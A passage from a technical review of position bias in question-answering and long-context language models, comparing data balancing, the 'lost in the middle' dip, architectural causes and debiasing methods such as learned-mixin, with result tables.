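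A rough calculation shows how little skew this takes. On FineWeb-PosQ, a benchmark of longer web texts, the begin-trained Qwen3 scored 0.749 on evidence in the first part of the document and an average of 0.514 on the middle and end. The balanced version scored 0.639 and 0.587. If a share $a$ of a test's evidence is in the first part and the rest is split evenly, the two models tie when

$$0.749a + 0.514(1-a) = 0.639a + 0.587(1-a)$$

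which gives $a = 0.40$. An even spread would be 0.33, so a mild lean towards the start is enough to put the begin-trained model ahead. For ModernBERT-base, the same calculation gives 0.58.

The drop in scores from balancing also varies between models. BERT averaged 0.334 on the three datasets after training on data with answers at the beginning of documents, and 0.229 after balanced training. Qwen3 averaged nearly the same in both cases (0.564 and 0.561), and TinyLlama scored slightly higher after balanced training.

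Whether a lower score on such a test is a real loss depends on what people will search for. If users mostly ask what an encyclopedia article states in its opening lines, a retriever that favours openings serves them better, and balancing would make their results worse. If they search contracts or medical records, where the relevant passage can be anywhere, FEVER's 0.491 is little help in predicting how often the retriever will miss it.

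## Language models trained on evidence placed throughout long inputs

A generative language model writes its answer word by word instead of marking a span. Suppose the lighthouse passage is the tenth of twenty documents in front of the question "Who repaired the lamp?" The training label is now the text "Marta Hale", and the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1},\, q,\, x_1, \dots, x_K)$$

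where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, $q$ the question and $x_1, \dots, x_K$ the documents. The label no longer contains the numbers 16 and 17, so no training step directly raises the score of a particular place. Ko and colleagues expected models of this kind to rely less on position. But the model still has to take the name from one document out of twenty, and if it reads some parts of its input less well than others, its accuracy will depend on where that document happens to be.

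### The dip in the middle, in 2023 and since

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) named the problem in *Lost in the Middle*. They varied the position of the document containing the answer among distractors, which are documents without it. Accuracy was highest when the answer document came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle, so accuracy plotted against position forms a U. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), which extends the work to questions with several pieces of evidence, none of the models they examined did equally well at all positions. For GPT-3.5, the drop could exceed 20 points.

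Newer models do much better on a similar test. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 questions per language, giving them 20 documents for each question and putting the answer document in five different positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and between 2.1 and 3.5 points for the other seven, which included DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2. A gap of 2 points is only 10 questions out of 500, so some of the measured gap may be due to chance. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 6.2 points.

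"Thinking" models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, had even flatter curves. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. Without thinking, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 25 of them and missed the most relevant document in 18.

This test is easier than the original in one respect, because the 19 distractors were random documents from the same dataset, whereas a search engine returns documents that resemble the right one. *BERAG* (2026), a study of questions about images, found that Qwen3-VL still did much better when the right document was among the first four of twenty, though the study used only 256 questions. So the dip has shrunk a great deal in large models on short inputs with easy distractors, but it is less clear how much it has shrunk in other settings.

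### Two early recipes for the training data

An, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*, suspected that models may learn from their training data that the middle of a long input matters less. When a model learns to predict the next word, the most useful clues are usually nearby, and in later training on instructions, the message that governs the whole response usually comes first.

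To counter this, they built training examples from news texts of about 600 tokens. They cut a random 128-token segment from each text, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote a question and answer specific to that segment. They then shuffled the segment with random segments from other texts and joined them all into one input. Input lengths were spread evenly from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the longest inputs contained about 250 segments, only one of which was needed to answer the question. In a second type of example, the question required at least two segments of the same text, which shuffling could place far apart.

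The full dataset had 1.1 million examples with one relevant segment, 300,000 with several, and 350,000 short or general ones to preserve the model's other abilities. Training Mistral-7B on it took about 300 GPU days. The researchers tested the trained model, FILM-7B, on three tasks with inputs of about 32,000 tokens: finding a sentence among paper abstracts, a function name in code, and an entry in a database. Averaged over the tasks, the score rose from 47.3 to 85.9, and the gap between the best and worst positions fell from 56.2 to 13.9 points. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test with short inputs, hardly changed, going from 59.3 to 59.2.

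He, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Never Lost in the Middle*, worked on Chinese and used far fewer examples. They first trained a 13-billion-parameter model on about 300,000 general examples to extend its input to 8,000 tokens, and then on 90,000 examples, mostly questions with several documents. For 70% of the question-answering data, the distractors came from a search engine, which made them hard to tell from the right document. They also taught the model to repeat the question, list the numbers of the relevant documents, and only then answer.

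He et al. tested this model on matching a summary to its passage, with the passage in position 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20. It scored around 99% at every position, while most of the other open models lost accuracy from the tenth position onwards. Spreading the evidence across positions was only part of the training method. The researchers shuffled the documents in only half of the examples, so the beginning probably still held more than its share of the evidence. When they removed the first two steps from the target text, accuracy on the matching task fell from 98.5% to 1.3%, presumably because the model had no longer practised naming a document by its number.

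### Placement or just more practice?

Both recipes gave the models more training on long inputs, more practice at picking a document out of many, and evidence in more positions. Any of these changes could improve accuracy when the evidence is in the middle of the input.

Training on long inputs can by itself make a model less sensitive to where evidence appears. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked Hunyuan-A13B during continued training on long texts. At first, the model was worst at using a planted sentence when the sentence was 30–80% of the way through an input of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. This weakness lessened as training continued.

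He and colleagues included a partial control. After only the first stage, the model scored 8.7 on questions with several documents. Adding the second-stage data with plain answers as targets raised this to 37.8, and the three-step targets raised it to 44.6. Extending the input was therefore not enough, but the second stage also taught the task itself, so the 29-point gain does not measure the effect of placement alone. An and colleagues did not train a version on the same amount of data with the evidence only at the ends, which would have isolated that effect.

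Not every long-input dataset keeps a model's accuracy steady as the evidence moves. *LongCrafter* (2026) compared models trained on different synthetic datasets, testing them with the evidence in five places among 20 documents. Models trained on LongCrafter's own data stayed near 100% accuracy. A Qwen2.5-7B trained on another dataset, LongReward, fell to about 40% as the evidence moved later. However, these datasets differ in many ways besides evidence placement.

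Two studies trained models on the same documents in different orders. *OpenDecoder* (2026) used search results in their original order, reversed and shuffled. Reversing them, which put the best results next to the question, worked better than keeping the original order. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) trained models to quote evidence from long inputs. Training without shuffling made the models quote more evidence but hardly changed where in the input it came from. Shuffling could reduce this position bias, but with some loss of quality in the evidence and citations.

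### An experiment that changes only the arrangement

In the best-controlled study, *Make Position Uninformative*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed only how the documents were arranged, keeping the questions, target answers and number of training steps the same.

Their starting point is a calculation of what an ideal reader would learn. Let $r_j$ be the probability such a reader gives to document $j$ being the one with the answer. If the distractors are independent of one another, then

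$$\ln r_j = \ln \pi(j) + \ln \frac{F_1(x_j)}{F_{0,j}(x_j)} + c$$

Here $\pi(j)$ is the share of training examples with the answer document in place $j$. $F_1(x_j)$ is how likely an answer document is to look like $x_j$, and $F_{0,j}(x_j)$ is how likely a distractor in place $j$ is to look like $x_j$. The constant $c$ is the same for every place.

Position balancing makes the answer equally likely to appear in every position. A convincing document can still be stronger evidence in some positions than in others, because search engines put the most convincing documents first. Suppose 90% of answer documents look as if they answer the question, compared with 60% of distractors in first place and 10% of those in last place. An answer document is then 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as likely as a distractor to look convincing in first place, and 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely in last place. Given two equally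 convincing documents, one in each place, the ideal reader would prefer the last one by six to one. Shuffling the distractors removes this difference.

The researchers tested this on Vicuna-7B with 2,287 training questions, each with one answer document and 19 distractors that shared many words with the question. They trained an adapter, a small set of added weights equal to 0.25% of the model, and left the original weights fixed. Another language model judged the answers without seeing the documents or their order. The table gives accuracy on 452 questions for models trained on the dataset's reference answers. The two trained versions differ only in the order of the distractors.

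| Vicuna-7B, 20 documents | First place | Places 5, 10 and 15 | Last place | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.8 | 52.3 | 63.5 | 56.6 |
| Trained, distractors in search order | 53.3 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 63.4 |
| Trained, distractors shuffled | 62.2 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 64.6 |

Both versions raised scores by about 13 points when the answer was in the middle. The order of the distractors mattered mainly when the answer was at the beginning, where search order lowered the score by 9.5 points and shuffling lowered it by almost nothing. The average rose by 8 points with shuffled distractors and by 6.8 points with distractors in search order. Most of the average gain here therefore does not depend on distractor order, which mainly affects how evenly the gain is spread across answer positions.

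Answer position also mattered. Putting the answer document only in positions 11 to 20 tilted the curve towards the end more than in any other version, and reversing the search order tilted it towards the beginning. All of these tilts are in the direction the formula predicts, although a small adapter on a model with existing biases is far from an ideal reader.

For their main method, Ma and colleagues shuffled everything and replaced the reference answers with the answers the model gave when it saw only the right document. The next table shows accuracy before and after this training, which always used 20 documents. The positions are evenly spaced from first to last, and the Vicuna figures come from 735 questions that the researchers held out until the end.

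| Model and test | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, 20 documents, before | 58.0 | 49.1 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 58.0 | 0.195 |
| Vicuna-7B, 20 documents, after | 55.1 | 57.0 | 61.1 | 64.5 | 65.7 | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 20 documents, before | 67.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 58.8 | 62.4 | 0.122 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 20 documents, after | 73.5 | 69.5 | 71.7 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 0.054 |
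| Qwen2.5-7B, 30 documents, before | 67.3 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 56.4 | 63.1 | 0.201 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 30 documents, after | 73.5 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 70.8 | 68.8 | 0.064 |

The PSI values are calculated from the accuracies. Qwen2.5-7B improved at every position, and its accuracy curve became nearly flat. Vicuna's curve no longer dips but now rises towards the end, so its PSI barely changed even though its lowest score rose by 8.4 points.

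The gains were smaller in larger models, averaging 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-32B. Training on just 392 questions raised Vicuna's average accuracy, but its accuracy when the evidence came first fell by 6.9 points. The training also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on LongBench, a collection of 16 long-input tasks. The score fell by 1.5 points when the model was trained on its own answers and by 4.4 when it was trained on the reference answers, which taught it to reply in about two words even when a task needed more.

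In *BERAG*, neither ordinary fine-tuning nor training on preferred answers removed the dip in Qwen2-VL. For reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, no published comparison seems to vary only the position of the evidence. *LongR* (2026) checked whether its reward favoured evidence in certain positions. The average reward was 0.86 for evidence near the front and in the middle, and slightly lower near the end. This does not show that the trained model uses evidence equally well wherever it appears.

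### What the architecture contributes

Several studies trace part of the U-shaped curve to the way these models are built, so changing the training data may not remove it completely.

Almost all generative language models are decoders like GPT-2. Their attention runs only backwards (causal attention), so the earlier a word appears, the more words it can influence. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that this advantage grows from layer to layer, because the representations of later words already contain information from earlier ones.

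A toy calculation with four words shows how this happens. Suppose that each word spreads its attention equally over itself and all earlier words. After one layer, the fourth word has drawn a quarter of its content from each word. After two layers, the share that comes from word $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=j}^{4}\frac{1}{i}$$

which gives 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06 for the four words. Real models also have residual connections, which carry each word's previous content forward. If half of every word's new content comes from its own old content, the shares become 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39. The beginning and end now lead, and the model has not learned anything yet.

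In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) works this out for many layers and finds the same shape in untrained Qwen2 and GPT-2 models. The shape is identical with and without rotary position encoding, which many current models use to represent word order.

Rotary encoding also introduces a position bias. It rotates each word's vectors by angles that grow with the word's position, so the match between two words depends partly on the distance between them and tends to weaken as that distance grows. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) concludes that causal attention generally favours distant content and rotary encoding favours nearby content. The paper's remedy, PINE, changes both when the model is used, so that the order of the documents no longer affects the output. It requires no training.

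Training data may also explain the U-shaped pattern. A 2025 paper, also titled *Lost in the Middle* like Liu and colleagues' earlier study, found that tasks requiring recall from far back made models favour the beginning, tasks weighted towards recent material made them favour the end, and training on both produced the U. This explanation is compatible with the architectural one, since the paper also found that architecture influenced the result. *Mixing Matters* (2026) compared models with and without standard attention and found an advantage for the end in all families, while the treatment of the beginning varied. The study was small and used existing models, so the right next step is to compare matched systems trained on the same data, as it recommends.

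Changing only the training data can still help when a model has a built-in preference, and Chowdhury explicitly does not claim otherwise. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 attention heads (the parts of a layer that determine which words it draws on) that attended most to the answer document in Vicuna. They split each head's score for a document into a part that depended on the document's position and a part that depended on its content. After training, the ratio of the position part to the content part fell from 1.15 to 0.72. The extra attention that early words get from causal attention stayed the same, so the training had outweighed the preference without removing it.

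Training on evidence placed throughout the input cannot overcome every limit. An and colleagues repeated their training with a sliding window, which lets each token attend directly only to the previous 4,000 tokens. Accuracy dropped sharply once the evidence was further than that from the question, regardless of where the evidence had been in training.

Distance in the rotary encoding is another. Vicuna's rise towards the end came from there, as Ma and colleagues showed by shrinking the position steps within the documents to three quarters of their normal size at test time. This raised accuracy in first place by 8.0 points on the reserved questions and made the curve almost flat. The same change made the untrained model's curve less even, because it lifted the first place and left the middle where it was. The dip and the tilt therefore had separate causes, and the training data had fixed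 only the dip. (The smaller steps also made the model drop characters when copying long strings, unless it was retrained with normal steps inside each document.)

An and colleagues found something similar when training on a fifth of their data. They raised a setting called the base from 1 million to 10 million, which makes the rotary angles grow more slowly, and the gap between the best and worst positions fell from 23.6 to 14.3 points. Training on the full dataset with the original base reduced the gap about as much, to 13.9 points.

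### Longer inputs and more pieces of evidence

The 30-document results in the table above are the clearest sign that the benefit of even placement carries over to longer inputs, since training used only 20 documents. The average improvement was 11.4 points with 30 documents, compared with 9.4 with 20. Qwen2.5-7B also improved from 92.0% to 94.4% on a task it had not been trained on, looking up one of 300 key–value pairs.

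Even with 30 documents, which total only a few thousand tokens, the result depends on the model. After training, a version of Vicuna with a 16,000-token window was about equally accurate wherever the answer appeared among 20 documents. With 30 documents, position mattered again, and accuracy was 63.9% when the answer was in the first document and 73.7% when it was in the last. These inputs had 4,300 to 6,700 tokens, less than half of what the model can accept.

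The positional bias that training has to counter also changes with input length. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that the dip in performance for evidence in the middle was strongest when the input filled up to half of a model's context window. Beyond that, the advantage of evidence at the beginning faded, and models mostly favoured evidence nearer the end. *HELMET* (2024) tested models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and often found that they did even worse with evidence at the beginning than in the middle. A model trained to handle all positions equally well at one length may therefore show a positional bias at another.

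*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested three models at up to 32,000 tokens and found that they used the evidence less as inputs grew longer, and that the size of the drop depended on where the evidence was placed. The Qwen models recovered nearly all of the benefit when given the same evidence in compact form, so their main difficulty was finding it.

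Neither of the early recipes shows whether the training works on inputs much longer than those used in training. An and colleagues tested FILM-7B at about 32,000 tokens, the longest inputs it had trained on. He and colleagues trained at 8,000 tokens and reported a good score on a test averaging nearly 16,000, but the right documents in that test were at the beginning. When they shuffled the first ten documents, their model lost 3.7 points and ChatGLM2-6B-32K lost 17.3. This shows that their model is somewhat robust to document order near the start of the input, but they did not test the rest of the input.

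Vicuna trained by Ma and colleagues on questions with one answer document each scored 4.8 points lower on one version of MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several documents, and slightly higher on another. FILM-7B, which had trained on questions about several segments, gained 18.2 points on MuSiQue and 19.7 on HotpotQA. Some of FILM-7B's gains may come from the style of its answers. Because the F1 measure gives higher scores to brief replies, training Vicuna on short reference answers raised its HotpotQA score by 10.7 points, even though each training question had only one answer document.

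## Robust training methods and how they compare with balancing

Discarding, repeating and weighting examples cannot fix a training set whose answers are all in the first sentence. Other methods leave the passages unchanged and change how the model is trained. Ko and colleagues tried four of these methods on the 28,263 SQuAD examples whose answers are in the first sentence. They used the same examples to test shuffling, so the four methods can be compared directly with that kind of balancing.

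### Training alongside a model of the bias

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, proposed a general method for countering any shortcut that someone can describe in advance. They first build a bias model, a simple predictor that uses only the shortcut cue. They then train the main model alongside it, computing the loss from the two models' combined prediction. Where the bias model already predicts the right answer, learning the same cue does little to reduce the main model's loss. At test time they use only the main model.

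The simplest combination is the bias product:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

Here $p$ contains the main model's probabilities for the words of the passage and $b$ contains the bias model's. Combining them means multiplying each word's two probabilities and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. If the main model gives two words 0.5 each and the bias model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the combined probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

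The justification comes from Bayes' rule. Let $c$ be a possible answer, $x^b$ the shortcut cue and $x^{-b}$ everything else in the example. If the cue and the rest are independent once the right answer is fixed, then

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(c \mid x^{-b}) \, \frac{p(c \mid x^b)}{p(c)}$$

The bias model supplies $p(c \mid x^b)$, which leaves the main model the job of estimating the answer from everything except the cue. (Clark and colleagues leave out $p(c)$, for reasons that differ between their datasets.)

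The independence assumption often fails. In NewsQA, for example, questions about people have early answers more often than other questions do, so the wording of a question gives some indication of how reliable position will be. Learned-mixin allows for this with a strength $g$ that depends on the example $x$:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + g(x) \log b)$$

An extra linear layer computes $g$ from the main model's hidden states. The softplus function, $\ln(1 + e^z)$, then keeps $g$ positive so that the model cannot reverse the bias model's preferences. At $g = 1$ the method is the same as the bias product, and at $g = 0$ the bias model has no influence.

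Clark and colleagues showed why the strength matters in an experiment on textual entailment (deciding how one sentence relates to another), not question answering. They added two tokens to each example. The first usually gave away the label, and the second showed whether the first was random. With the bias product, the main model learned to subtract the bias model's prediction when the first token was random. In those cases it gave the class named by that token an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give a third. Learned-mixin gave 34.5%, and its $g$ was practically 0 when the first token was random and averaged 1.91 otherwise.

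With learned-mixin, the main model can still learn the shortcut itself and set $g$ to 0. Clark and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this, but the penalty has a setting that needs tuning, and they tuned it on the test set because they lacked suitable development data.

### Answer priors and a worked example

The bias model for answer position can be a table of frequencies, which Ko and colleagues call an answer prior. Their word-level prior is the share of training answers that start at each word position, with a second table for end positions. Their sentence-level prior gives every word in a sentence the share of training answers found in sentences at that position. Neither prior needs training, and they published the position statistics with their code.

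Ko and colleagues used the frequency itself where the formulas call for the logarithm of a probability. On the first-sentence set, $\log b$ is therefore 1 for every word in the first sentence and 0 for every other word.

For example, an invented 20-word passage has two sentences of ten words each. The answer starts in the first sentence, and the untrained model gives every word a probability of 0.05. If $g$ is treated as fixed, the derivative of the start loss is $\hat{p}_i - y_i$, the same as before but with the combined probability in place of the model's own. The sum of the derivatives over the ten words of the second sentence measures how strongly training pushes the model away from that sentence.

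| Training | Each word of sentence 1 | Each word of sentence 2 | Total push against sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias model | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| Bias product | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.27 |
| Learned-mixin, $g = 7.42$ | 0.100 | 0.00006 | 0.0006 |

The last two totals are $1/(1+e)$ and $1/(1+e^{7.42})$. The value 7.42 is the average that Ko and colleagues report for BERT during training.

Training with the bias product still pushes down the main model's probability for the second sentence in every example, about half as strongly as before. For the combined probability of that sentence to fall to 1%, the main model's probability has to fall to 2.7%, and by then the main model has learned nearly the whole shortcut.

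A true logarithm would have had a much stronger effect. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the push would vanish. Even if the frequencies 1 and 0 were replaced with 0.999 and 0.001 to avoid the infinity, the push would be only 0.001. A $g$ of 7.42 on Ko and colleagues' scale corresponds to odds of 1,669 to 1 in favour of the first sentence, so learned-mixin may succeed here largely because it restores the strength lost by omitting the logarithm. Running the bias product with real logarithms would test this, but Ko and colleagues report no such run.

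It also makes sense that $g$ grew so large, because a larger $g$ always lowers the loss when the prior is right in every training example. In the 20-word passage, the loss falls from $\ln 20 = 3.00$ at $g = 0$ towards $\ln 10 = 2.30$ as $g$ increases. This is consistent with Ko and colleagues' finding that the penalty against ignoring the bias made little difference.

### Results on first-sentence answers

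The table gives BERT's F1 after training on the first-sentence set.

| Method | First-sentence answers | Later answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 85.81 | 12.12 | 37.48 |
| Random positions | 80.73 | 34.63 | 50.49 |
| Entropy regularisation | 86.17 | 15.72 | 39.96 |
| Bias product, word-level prior | 87.08 | 12.88 | 38.41 |
| Learned-mixin, word-level prior | 86.56 | 13.43 | 38.59 |
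| Bias product, sentence-level prior | 87.06 | 18.73 | 42.24 |
| Learned-mixin, sentence-level prior | 85.15 | 79.79 | 81.64 |

Only learned-mixin with the sentence-level prior comes close to solving the problem, and it costs less than one point on first-sentence answers.

Ko and colleagues attribute the failure of the word-level prior to its softer distribution, and the missing logarithm probably makes this worse. If answers start equally often at each of the first 25 words, the frequency at each is 0.04. Even multiplied by 7.42, this favours an early word over a late one by a factor of only 1.35. Real logarithms would still have ruled out the positions where no answer ever started. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether word-level priors can work in general.

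Random positions, which give words irregularly spaced position numbers, produced the next best score. Their limited success is understandable, because the numbers still rise from one word to the next. The word in slot 16 gets a number that averages 21 and mostly lies between 16 and 27, while the word in slot 150 gets one between about 187 and 213. The model can no longer identify early words exactly from their numbers, but those numbers are always low, so "answers have low numbers" is still a good rule on this training set.

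Entropy regularisation was the attempt to even out how much of each word survives in BERT's last layer. It rescales the cosine similarities between words and their hidden states so that they add up to one, and rewards a high entropy of the result:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L - \lambda H(a), \qquad a_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

Ko and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5. The reward is greatest when all the similarities are equal, but the output layer can still give early words higher scores.

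Bias models also helped the other two architectures. With the sentence-level prior, BiDAF rose from 27.92 to 28.36 with the bias product and to 62.84 with learned-mixin. XLNet rose from 45.27 to 56.43 with the bias product and to 79.16 with learned-mixin. XLNet's gain from the bias product is larger than expected from the 20-word example. Its relative encodings may make the shortcut harder to learn, so halving the push toward it has more effect.

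### Other positions and datasets

Ko and colleagues repeated the training on the sets whose answers all appear in a later sentence. Each cell gives F1 on the full development set without treatment, with the bias product, and with learned-mixin.

| Training answers | BERT | XLNet | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sentence | 43.14 / 50.38 / 80.36 | 55.01 / 67.35 / 80.35 | 25.74 / 28.67 / 58.36 |
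| Third sentence | 52.89 / 60.99 / 77.91 | 54.56 / 70.89 / 79.99 | 19.04 / 18.39 / 53.80 |
| Fourth sentence | 58.01 / 62.69 / 73.72 | 58.74 / 76.55 / 80.12 | 16.50 / 17.78 / 39.51 |
| Fifth or later | 66.69 / 67.67 / 72.30 | 66.67 / 81.85 / 82.79 | 19.65 / 16.78 / 27.30 |

(BERT's 50.38 must be a misprint or sit beside one, because the published exact match for the same run is 52.89 and exact match cannot exceed F1.)

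Learned-mixin gives the highest score in every case, though BERT's improvement shrinks from 37 points when the training answers are in the second sentence to under 6 when they are in the fifth or later. Training on the later sets had lowered BERT's score less, and those sets are also smaller. XLNet's scores hardly depend on which sentence held the training answers, and on the last set the bias product does nearly as well as learned-mixin.

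The improvements on NewsQA and NaturalQuestions are smaller. These figures are BERT's F1 on the full development sets.

| Training answers | No treatment | Bias product | Learned-mixin |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA, all | 69.94 | 69.46 | 69.42 |
| NewsQA, first sentence | 27.99 | 28.81 | 44.50 |
| NewsQA, later sentences | 56.15 | 56.86 | 58.22 |
| NaturalQuestions, all | 78.79 | 78.84 | 79.04 |
| NaturalQuestions, first sentence | 56.79 | 56.77 | 72.83 |
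| NaturalQuestions, later sentences | 49.59 | 53.34 | 60.63 |

When trained only on examples with answers in the first sentence, learned-mixin recovered 86% of the performance lost relative to training on all the data on SQuAD, 73% on NaturalQuestions and only 39% on NewsQA. Some of the remaining 61% on NewsQA is due to the smaller training set, which no bias model can make up for. Lyu and colleagues also found that NewsQA's early and late questions differ in type, so a training set of early answers has too few examples of some kinds of question as well as of later answer positions. Ko and colleagues conclude that their methods prevent the drop in all cases, but this overstates the NewsQA result, a score of 44.50.

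The methods do almost no harm on complete training sets. BERT trained on all of SQuAD scored 88.63 with neither method, 88.87 with the bias product and 88.44 with learned-mixin. The prior is very weak here. Answer frequencies are 0.32 for the first sentence and 0.12 for the fourth, a difference of 0.20, so the bias product favours the first by a factor of only 1.2. There was also no gap between early and late answers to close.

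### Learned-mixin and shuffling on the same examples

Sentence shuffling, the balancing method that did best on the first-sentence set, used exactly the same questions.

| Model | Learned-mixin: F1 / exact match | Sentences shuffled: F1 / exact match |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81.64 / 73.33 | 81.90 / 73.37 |
| XLNet | 79.16 / 66.07 | 86.18 / 77.83 |
| BiDAF | 62.84 / 52.43 | 65.20 / 54.40 |

Shuffling works at least as well as learned-mixin for all three models. BERT's difference is too small to be meaningful in single runs, but XLNet scores 7 points higher in F1 and nearly 12 higher in exact match with shuffling. Learned-mixin seems to have made XLNet worse at finding where an answer begins and ends. On first-sentence questions, its F1 fell from 87.24 to 82.05 and its exact match from 78.99 to 68.82, so many of its answers must overlap with the correct answer without matching it exactly. Ko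 and colleagues do not explain this, and BERT shows no similar drop.

The 20-word example suggests why the two methods differ. With $g$ at 7.42, each word of the first sentence has a combined probability of 0.1, as it would if there were no second sentence. Learned-mixin therefore affects the loss in the same way as cutting the passage to its first sentence. The results are also similar for BERT and BiDAF, where cutting gave 81.18 and 63.21, but less so for XLNet, where it gave 82.84. Unlike shuffling, neither learned-mixin nor cutting gives the model any practice on later sentences.

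Learned-mixin does leave the text intact, which should be an advantage on questions that require combining several sentences. SQuAD has too few such questions to show whether it is, and Ko and colleagues did not compare the two methods on any other dataset.

Learned-mixin needs a description of the shortcut accurate enough to serve as a bias model. Shuffling needs no record of where the answers were, but the passages must remain usable after their sentences are reordered. At least in the forms that worked, both methods depend on a program that finds sentence boundaries. Learned-mixin is easier to extend to cues that reordering cannot remove, such as the distance between the answer and the question's words, because only the bias model has to change.

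When the data are extreme, this extra knowledge does not help the weighting method that Clark and colleagues used as their baseline. The method weights each example by one minus the probability that the bias model assigns to the right answer. If the bias model always gives the right sentence a probability of one, every weight is zero and there is nothing left to train on.

### Does debiasing cost accuracy on familiar data?

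Niu and Zhang (2021), in *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering*, object that methods like these do well on unusual test data by giving up accuracy on data that resembles the training set. They argue that many debiasing methods assume the test distribution is very different from the training distribution, or even its reverse, and so help only someone who already knows what the test data will look like.

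Their remedy trains a model on targets from two sources. One is the true label, which reflects the training distribution. The other is the prediction of a teacher model with the bias removed. For each example they compare the confidence in the right answer with the bias, $s^{\text{ID}}$, and without it, $s^{\text{OOD}}$, and give the true label the weight

$$w^{\text{ID}} = \frac{s^{\text{OOD}}}{s^{\text{ID}} + s^{\text{OOD}}}$$

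Suppose the teacher gives the right answer 0.9 with the positional cue and 0.3 without it. The true label then gets a weight of 0.25 and the debiased prediction 0.75, so the target for the right answer is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475. The new model thus learns less from an example that the cue makes easy. (In practice, a version that measures confidence by the loss gave steadier improvements.)

Niu and Zhang tested this method on questions about images and on Ko and colleagues' first-sentence SQuAD set. They report that it matched other debiasing methods on unfamiliar data while losing little or nothing on familiar data. For position bias in SQuAD, the other methods' losses on familiar data were not always large. On first-sentence questions, learned-mixin lowered F1 by 0.66 points for BERT, 5.19 for XLNet and 6.12 for BiDAF, so Niu and Zhang's objection is stronger for XLNet and BiDAF.

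### Reading one sentence at a time

Tran and Kretchmar's Single-Sentence Reader removes position altogether by rewriting each sentence to stand alone and searching it separately. The readers, trained partly on questions paired with the wrong sentence, sometimes found no answer in any sentence. For their best results, Tran and Kretchmar kept the two most probable predictions for each sentence, so that a text span remained even when "no answer" ranked first. This raised F1, but the system could no longer refuse questions that the passage cannot answer.

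| Model | First-sentence answers | Later answers | Later answers, ordinary training sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 80.8 | 72.5 | 84.8 |
| BERT large | 85.6 | 76.4 | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa base | 86.0 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| RoBERTa large | 89.2 | 80.8 | 93.2 |
| SpanBERT base | 83.2 | 74.6 | 89.0 |
| SpanBERT large | 87.3 | 78.2 | 92.5 |

On later answers, the readers remain 12 to 14 points behind the same models trained on an ordinary sample. Larger models do not narrow that gap, so Tran and Kretchmar's phrase "nearly match" overstates the result. BERT base also does worse on later answers than it did when trained with learned-mixin, where it scored 79.79, although the two studies split sentences slightly differently.

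Much of the trouble comes from the rewriting step. In one passage about the Denver Broncos' defence, a T5 language model was supposed to rewrite the sentence that gave Derek Wolfe's number of sacks. It copied the preceding sentence instead, so the answer was lost. Tran and Kretchmar also acknowledge that the method is much slower at test time and that training data for the rewriting step exist only in English. Learned-mixin has none of these drawbacks after training, because it leaves an ordinary model.

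### When the bias model is itself trained

Ko and colleagues could take their bias model directly from a table, but most shortcuts have no such table. A comparison by Mikula and colleagues shows how much harder the method is without one. They trained BERT on SQuAD with three treatments for each of six shortcuts. Two of the six concern the answer's position: its distance in words from the question's words, and whether it comes before or after the question's subject. Sentence position is not among the six.

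The three treatments were repeating examples until the two groups were equal in size, learned-mixin, and confidence regularisation. Confidence regularisation trains a new model to imitate the probabilities of an ordinarily trained teacher, scaled down for examples that a bias model finds easy. Mikula and colleagues used a BERT trained from scratch on the easy examples as the bias model for both learned-mixin and confidence regularisation.

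The table shows how F1 changed on three datasets that the models had not trained on. Ordinary training gave an F1 of 29.8 on AdversarialQA, 67.8 on NaturalQuestions and 46.1 on TriviaQA.

| Treatment | Mean change, all six shortcuts | Targeting word distance | Targeting subject position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating examples | −0.45 | +0.5 / +1.3 / 0.0 | −1.6 / −0.7 / −2.2 |
| Learned-mixin | −5.31 | +0.9 / −6.4 / +1.5 | −1.3 / −14.8 / −1.3 |
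| Confidence regularisation | +2.33 | +1.4 / +7.5 / −0.5 | 0.0 / +5.1 / +1.6 |

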